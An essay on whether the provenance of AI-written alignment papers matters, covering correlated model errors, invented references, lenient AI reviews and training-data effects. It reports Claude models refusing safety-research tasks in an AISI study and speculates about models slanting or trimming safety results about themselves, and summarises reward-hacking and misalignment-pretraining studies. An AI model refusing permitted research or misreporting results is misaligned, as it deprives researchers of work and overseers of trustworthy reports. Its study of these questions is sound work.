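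Several readers of *LLM-generated text is not testimony* objected that who wrote a text matters little if its claims can be checked. One said that for most texts they care how well the words match the world, not what the writer was thinking. Another said that TsviBT's view would make ad hominem attacks good reasoning. That objection works for arguments, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on the writer's honesty, but not for first-hand reports, where the reader has to judge whether the writer is honest. Many research posts contain both.

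The critics also deny that authors need to choose their own words. On the EA Forum, Dawn Drescher compared a model's help with ordinary ghostwriting. Nick Laing takes the strict but consistent position that human ghostwriting is wrong too. A commenter on TsviBT's post agreed that the objection applies to ghostwriters, but thought ghostwriting had never been much of a problem because ghostwriters cost so much more than a model.

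Authors can also endorse words they didn't choose. Another of TsviBT's readers noted that if someone shares a model's summary of a document and says they reviewed it closely and found it accurate, that statement is testimony. TsviBT partly allows for this, conceding that the objection weakens the more an author changes a model's text, but argues that an author who has investigated a surprising claim thoroughly could write something better unaided. A reader called this false, because making a text readable is a separate skill that not everyone has. *midtermist12's quick takes* raises the concern that experts with only an hour to spare, or with limited English, will post nothing if readers are harsher on prose that sounds like AI.

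An author's endorsement can be unreliable in practice. In 2025 LessWrong let authors use a model as an assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result, but the moderators came to distrust people's judgement of what they could vouch for. Writing a paragraph by hand is some evidence that the author has thought about it, whereas signing a finished one takes only a second. TsviBT adds that the effort of writing produces new thoughts. An author's own wording is therefore useful to readers partly as a sign of care, much as it was to the NeurIPS chairs.

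However, wording is an unreliable sign of how sound the reasoning is. As Brad West argued on the EA Forum, a rule about wording would allow an author to restate a model's faulty reasoning in their own words, but would flag one who checks every step and uses a model to refine the wording over many rounds.

LessWrong users discussed a possible real case, a featured post about solar storms that drew on research done with a model's help. Jeffrey Heninger showed the post to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". Someone who had defended featuring it then accepted that it probably had more errors than he would have wanted, but thought its main thesis still held and most complaints about the use of models missed the point. One user said they cared far more about whether a model had supplied the facts than about who chose the words. Another replied that relying on bad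 model output is much like relying on a bad Google search.

West's objection is a good argument against judging posts by their wording. But it concerns where the reasoning came from, which is also part of a text's provenance, so it doesn't show that origin is irrelevant. Even Laing, who cares most about the words, wrote in *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?* (2026) that the source of the ideas and structure might matter more in the long run.

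### Proofs, experiments and judgements

Most safety research falls between two extreme cases described by a commenter on TsviBT's post. In the first, someone posts a 2,000-digit number that is easy to verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The commenter argued that this number would be just as valuable if a model had found it. But a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses would, in the commenter's view, be worthless if a model had made them up, even if nobody could tell.

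| Kind of work | What a reader can check | What still rests on trust | What a reader most needs to know about its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Every step, and whether the definitions fit | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Experiment with released code and data | The analysis, and at greater cost the result | What the researchers tried and left out | Who or what did the research |
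| Experiment on an unreleased model | Little beyond whether the numbers are consistent | The result itself | Who did the research and who vouches for it |
| Threat model or conceptual argument | Whether the conclusion follows | Whether the premises are plausible and the author ignored objections | Who vouches for it |
| Report of surprise or personal experience | Very little | Nearly everything | Who vouches for it and who chose the words |

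A machine-checked proof can still mislead someone who doesn't read its definitions. For example, a proof might show that a certain kind of agent never resists shutdown, but define resistance so narrowly that persuading the operator to leave the agent running doesn't count. A reader can find this fault without knowing anything about the author.

An experiment is harder to check because the released files may be incomplete. Suppose an agent tests 20 ways of hiding a dangerous request in a spreadsheet, none of which changes how often a chatbot refuses. If each test has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work. If the paper reports only that one, anyone who reruns its code on its data will get the same misleading result. Testing on new data would probably expose the mistake, as would knowing about the other 19 tests.

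A negative result is even harder to assess. If researchers report finding no deception in a model, their code shows which tests they ran, but not how hard they tried to think of better ones. It also matters whether the model that did the work is also the one being evaluated, because a reader may then want someone else to judge the results.

Threat models, which describe how an AI system could come to cause harm, depend heavily on how confident the author is. If an argument has three steps, each with an 80% chance of being true given the previous ones, its conclusion is about 51% likely. If a language model changes "likely" to "may" at each step, and readers take that to mean 40%, they will put the conclusion at about 6%. LessWrong's moderators warn that authors often miss such changes, and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote on the EA Forum that language models are least helpful when he needs to convey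 exactly how sure he is.

Nobody has counted how often alignment writing makes each of these kinds of claim, and a single paper often makes several kinds. If a paper reports how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, someone with access to the same chatbot can repeat the measurement. But it is a matter of interpretation whether a lower refusal rate means that the chatbot failed to notice the danger or that it noticed and complied anyway. Such interpretations usually appear in the discussion section. In the most selective biomedical journals, machine-written text mostly appeared in closing remarks and passages on limitations. If safety papers are similar, models write most often in the parts that readers find hardest to check.

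### When tracing is cheaper than checking

For a machine-checked proof, running the checker is usually quicker than finding out who wrote it. For a personal report, tracing where the text came from may be the only option, but it can be easy. When readers questioned a LessWrong post that Buck had produced with Claude Opus 4.1's help, one concern was a sentence saying he had spent a lot of time online as a teenager. He published his original draft, which already contained that sentence.

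It often makes sense to trace the source of an experimental result before trying to reproduce it. Suppose rerunning an experiment takes 40 hours and questioning its author takes one. Rerunning ten experiments would take 400 hours. Questioning all ten authors and rerunning only the two experiments whose authors can't explain their results would take 90. This would miss honest mistakes and convincing lies by the other eight, so it suits decisions about what to read better than decisions about whether a model is safe to release.

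Readers also need an author whom they can reach and hold to account. Vasco Grilo cared more about this than about who wrote the words, and wondered on the EA Forum whether to ban anonymous users. That seems stricter than necessary, because a pseudonymous author can answer questions and build a reputation over many years.

Most readers will neither rerun an experiment nor question its author. If 200 people each spent 40 hours rerunning the same experiment, they would use 8,000 hours to learn what one of them could have told the rest. In practice, they rely on someone who reports rerunning it and getting the same result. That report is testimony, even though the original claim can be checked. If a model wrote the report, readers need to know whether any person or machine reran the experiment.

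## How could machine-written literature mislead alignment researchers?

Machine-written papers could mislead alignment researchers even if nobody means to deceive them. A weak paper can read like a careful one, different models can make the same mistake, and invented references regularly get through peer review. There is good evidence for each of these problems, but much less that models slant research on their own safety.

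### Good prose as a sign of good research

Readers have long treated precise, sophisticated writing as a rough sign of careful research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still is, using preprints from 2023 onward. They measured writing complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for preprints written without AI, but a lower chance for those written with AI help. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

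A dense, technical abstract can therefore be a good or bad sign depending on how the author produced it, so a reader who doesn't know how it was written learns little from the prose.

Much of the extra work falls on reviewers. The NeurIPS chairs argued that authors who submit machine-written text leave reviewers to do the checking. Suppose 60 of 100 papers are weak, a skim takes 15 minutes and a full reading takes three hours more. If reviewers can spot 40 of the weak papers by their bad writing while skimming, and read the rest in full, reviewing takes 205 hours. If the research is no worse but models have tidied the prose, so that reviewers spot only 10, it takes 295 hours.

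Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on authors' reputations instead. That would be hard on newcomers, and it is easy to put a well-known researcher's name on a paper they didn't write. 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026) describes a Times Higher Education investigation into obscure journals that publish AI-generated papers under famous names. The names include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have all warned about the risks of AI. Alan Said, a computer scientist in Gothenburg, complained about a paper published under his name that he hadn't written. The paper stayed online under another name, and two days later under a third.

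Other studies of AI-assisted writing are more reassuring. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analysed 69,209 papers in health informatics and linked AI help to more focused presentation, broader citation and more international authorship, though it doesn't claim the science was better. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that scientific writing and collaboration have mostly followed their earlier trends since 2022. But an average over all of science could hide large changes in a small field, such as the surge in submissions to the interpretability workshop.

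### Model-written reviews

Pangram flagged half the reviews at the 2026 workshop as at least partly AI-written, and 17% as entirely AI-written. The program chairs looked at how reviewers treated heavily AI-written papers, excluding any paper or review that Pangram couldn't classify confidently. These papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 in AI-written reviews and 3.08 in human-written ones. Only 24 of the papers received both kinds of review, and their scores averaged 1.38 points higher in the AI-written reviews.

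Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that the AI-written reviews went to better papers, but the reviewers may still differ. Someone who has a chatbot write their review may be short of time or expertise, and might have been generous anyway. AI-written reviews might also be generous regardless of who wrote the paper.

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined these possibilities with more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. This apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers, a difference of 0.38 points, shrank to 0.10 when they compared reviews of the same paper, and the remaining difference could be chance. They found no clear sign of favouritism among accepted papers.

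Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are lenient to weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers are more often weak. This can look like favouritism. Suppose a model rates every paper 6.5, while human reviewers give weak papers a 3 and good ones a 6. The model's scores are then 3.5 points higher than the humans' for weak papers and 0.5 points higher for good ones. If 60% of AI-assisted papers are weak but only 30% of the others are, the model's scores will average 2.3 points higher than the humans' for AI-assisted papers and 1.4 points higher for the others. The model will seem to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.9 points, although it gave every paper the same score.

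When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers by itself, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. People who used a model to help with their reviews distinguished good papers from bad ones better than GPT-4o did, but less well than people who reviewed without a model.

Sharma and colleagues' results don't rule out a small bias. When they split the papers by quality, each group contained between 29 and 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to detect a slight preference. In one analysis, they still found about half a point of extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers of medium quality.

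Controlled experiments give more support to self-preference. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which models rated their own text above other text. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three model reviewers all scored model-written papers above matched human ones. Thirteen people with graduate training judged the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the model's in 33.3%.

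The human check is weaker than it looks. It included only 30 judgements, which split 17 to 10 with three ties, and people with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The 15 pairs were also the ones the model reviewers were most likely to have misjudged.

A venue that relies on model-written reviews will probably accept more weak papers, whether models favour model-written text or are lenient to all weak papers. The venue could correct for favouritism by finding out who wrote each paper, but that information won't help if the models are lenient to all weak papers.

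### Why ten papers may be only two witnesses

When several teams reach the same conclusion, readers trust it more, because separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. Language models, however, often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

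Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much a second or third opinion from a model adds. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they are worth roughly this many independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose ten papers all conclude that a certain monitoring technique reliably catches deceptive models, and that models from one family did the analysis in all ten. The correlation between the two OpenAI models in Kohli's study was 0.44. At that rate, the ten papers are worth:

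10 / (1 + 9 × 0.44) ≈ 2.0 independent papers

A hundred correlated papers would provide only as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. If one paper multiplies the odds that the technique works by 4, ten independent papers would multiply them by about a million, but two would multiply them by only 16. After two, a reader who started at 50% should be about 94% confident instead of practically certain. This is a rough guide, because the formula strictly applies to averages and the correlation was estimated from short questions rather than research papers.

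Kohli also found that when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. The average correlation between families in Kohli's study was 0.39, so ten papers from ten families would be worth about 2.2 independent ones. The most highly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation can make so little difference. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the rate at which they both accept the same false claim is:

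*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one of their methods, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, this reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% would reduce that share to 6.8%. So a more accurate second model can help more than a more different one. In their data, switching to a different family changed the rate of shared errors by less than a percentage point, and with another method the rate went up.

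Taking a majority vote among models doesn't recover the lost information either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

People also share errors. By Kohli's estimate, ten human annotators provide about as much information as four to six independent ones. Researchers who all read the same forum and trained at the same few places may be even less independent. But papers contain evidence as well as judgement, so if the ten papers on monitoring each tested the technique on new data, the data are still ten separate samples. The shared errors would come from how the models designed the tests and interpreted the results, which matters a great deal when the question is what counts as deception.

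Readers can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses models that accept the false claim and reject the true one. An alignment researcher could use this check on a model that assesses papers by asking it whether a paper's results support a conclusion and, separately, whether they support the opposite conclusion.

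### Invented references

Invented references are the best-documented problem, because researchers can check whether a cited paper exists. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked two years of papers from three language technology conferences and confirmed each suspicious reference by hand. GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding such references, scanned the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, covered NeurIPS and three other conferences. The chairs of the 2026 ACL conference found invented references in papers they had already accepted.

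| Papers | Source | Papers with invented references |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | Sakai and colleagues | 20 of 7,236 (0.3%) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | Sakai and colleagues | 275 of 10,606 (2.6%) |
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted | GPTZero | 51 of 4,841 (1.1%) |
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted | Russinovich and colleagues | About 5%, with at least two each |
| ACL 2026, accepted | ACL | More than 100 |
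| ICLR 2026, under review | GPTZero | 50 of 300 (17%) |

The NeurIPS figure from Russinovich and colleagues is about five times GPTZero's, even though they counted only papers with two or more bad references. One reason may be that they included likely cases and citations that gave real papers largely wrong author lists, whereas GPTZero published only cases it had confirmed.

Invented references also appear well beyond these conferences. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from four large collections to real publications. Typing errors and gaps in the databases had always left some references unmatched, so they counted only the increase since language models came into use. They estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. About 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators.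 When biology preprints with unmatched references later appeared in journals, about 85% of the invented references were still there.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so they are not all worthless. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that NeurIPS suggested some authors had only used a model to format their citations. Sakai and colleagues add that authors may copy false entries from Google Scholar or a reference manager, so an invented reference doesn't prove that a model wrote the paper. It is still a warning sign, because by August 2025 the manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in those they accepted, even though the moderators don't systematically check references.

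An invented reference can mislead a reader who never looks it up. For example, a paper might claim that a safety test has been shown to be reliable and cite a study that doesn't exist. Russinovich and colleagues' software checked one venue's papers for about four cents each. At that rate, checking all 801 submissions to the interpretability workshop would have cost about $32. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that ICLR's automated checker had a significant false positive rate, so someone would still have to confirm the results.

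Invented results are a more serious danger, and none of these audits looked for them. Searching a database won't reveal a made-up refusal rate.

### When papers become training data

AI companies train new models on text from the web, so machine-written papers may influence later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. The text got worse with each generation, but much less so when they kept a tenth of the original data in every round.

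Real training data accumulates, since new papers don't delete old ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed why this matters using a simple statistical model. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the original. If the data accumulate, it is multiplied by:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

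After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original in the first case and about 1.55 times in the second, where it can never exceed 1.65 times, however many generations follow. So alignment papers are unlikely to ruin future models just by being machine-written.

The content of the papers may matter more. *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that models became more likely to exploit flaws in how they are scored after training on documents that said Claude does this. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the most severe behaviour.

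In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Filtering out text about AI made these choices less frequent, but adding documents about well-behaved AI worked better, reducing them from 45% to 9%. Ordinary later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

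These experiments used far more concentrated doses of such text than a few thousand alignment papers would provide. They also don't show that machine-written text is worse than human text on the same subject. Human researchers and novelists have described misaligned AI for decades, and models could add to the problem by producing much more of this writing.

Filtering can also miss traits that pass from one model to another through training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This didn't happen when the two models were built from different base models. If the same thing happened with ordinary prose, papers written by Claude could pass traits to later versions of Claude without any reader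 noticing. But the second model trained intensively on the first one's output, whereas papers by any one model make up a tiny part of a company's training data.

### Do models slant research about themselves?

A model that helps with safety research may be helping to decide how people will restrict or retrain models like it, so it may have a stake in the result if it has anything like interests. But a model can also distort research without such a motive, and most of the evidence is of distortion without a motive.

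Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the mistake as correct. If Claude graded another Claude model's answers in a safety test, it might therefore miss failures even if it applied a strict standard.

In a 2026 case study, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. It confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with safety-related tasks, citing concerns such as the direction of the research. Although refusals are easier to notice than sabotage, they could still influence the literature, because researchers with limited time may choose projects that their assistant will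 help with.

A model might understate the dangers of models like itself when writing a paper, but this is conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving a model the same safety results twice, attributed once to its own company's model and once to a rival's, and comparing the two papers it writes. If it called the same failures "rare" in one paper and "concerning" in the other, that would show a slant, but not whether the cause was self-interest or something the model had picked up from its training data.

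Even a slight slant could matter, because agents make many small decisions that nobody reviews. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 unsafe answers in 1,000 tests, and an agent discards 10 of them as faulty. The paper will report a failure rate of 4% instead of 5%. Each decision might look reasonable on its own, and an agent with no stake in the result could make the same mistakes.

### What the field gains

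But models also help researchers write more. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, after they began using AI. The largest gains, of 43% to 89%, went to researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom probably write in a second language. Researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained 24% to 46%. Alignment research is mostly done in English, so this is a good reason not to treat machine-written prose as a fault in itself.

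These figures count papers, not discoveries, and the people who chose to use AI might have started writing more even without it. The data also end in June 2024, before AI agents could do much of the research.

Models may also widen what researchers read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI cited more books and more recent work, without citing more of the already famous papers. But Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, the real references also leaned toward prominent authors. Both findings can be true, because a researcher who uses a model to find papers and then reads them may discover neglected work, while one who pastes in the model's suggestions gets the names it produces most readily.

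Models can also help find errors. They can check every reference in a large conference's papers, which would be impractical by hand, and look for bugs in code or gaps in a proof. Correlated errors limit this less than they limit voting. A checker that finds a real bug has helped even if it misses others, as long as someone confirms the bug and nobody takes a clean result as proof that the code works.

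### Which harms would better provenance reduce?

Reliable provenance would help most with shared errors. Readers who knew that one model family had analysed the data in ten papers could count them as about two independent papers and look for a replication by people using different methods. They would need a record of how the research was done as well as how the papers were written.

Knowing a paper's provenance would also restore some of the value of good writing as a signal, since complex prose means different things in human-written and AI-assisted papers. A confirmed signature from the named author would stop journals from using Stuart Russell's name without his permission. A record of the research would show when Claude had graded another Claude model's answers.

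Labels could help companies keep machine-written papers out of training data. But they wouldn't reduce the effect of text about misaligned AI, because people also write a lot of it. To remove that text, companies would have to filter by subject, and the resulting models might know less about the problems alignment researchers want help with.

Provenance hardly matters for invented references. Looking up every reference is easier than finding out who wrote it, and a false one is equally useless whether it came from a model or a careless person. Provenance also can't correct a mistake that every available model makes and that human researchers share. A perfectly documented paper could still be wrong about whether a model is deceiving its overseers, and the reviewers might be wrong in the same way.
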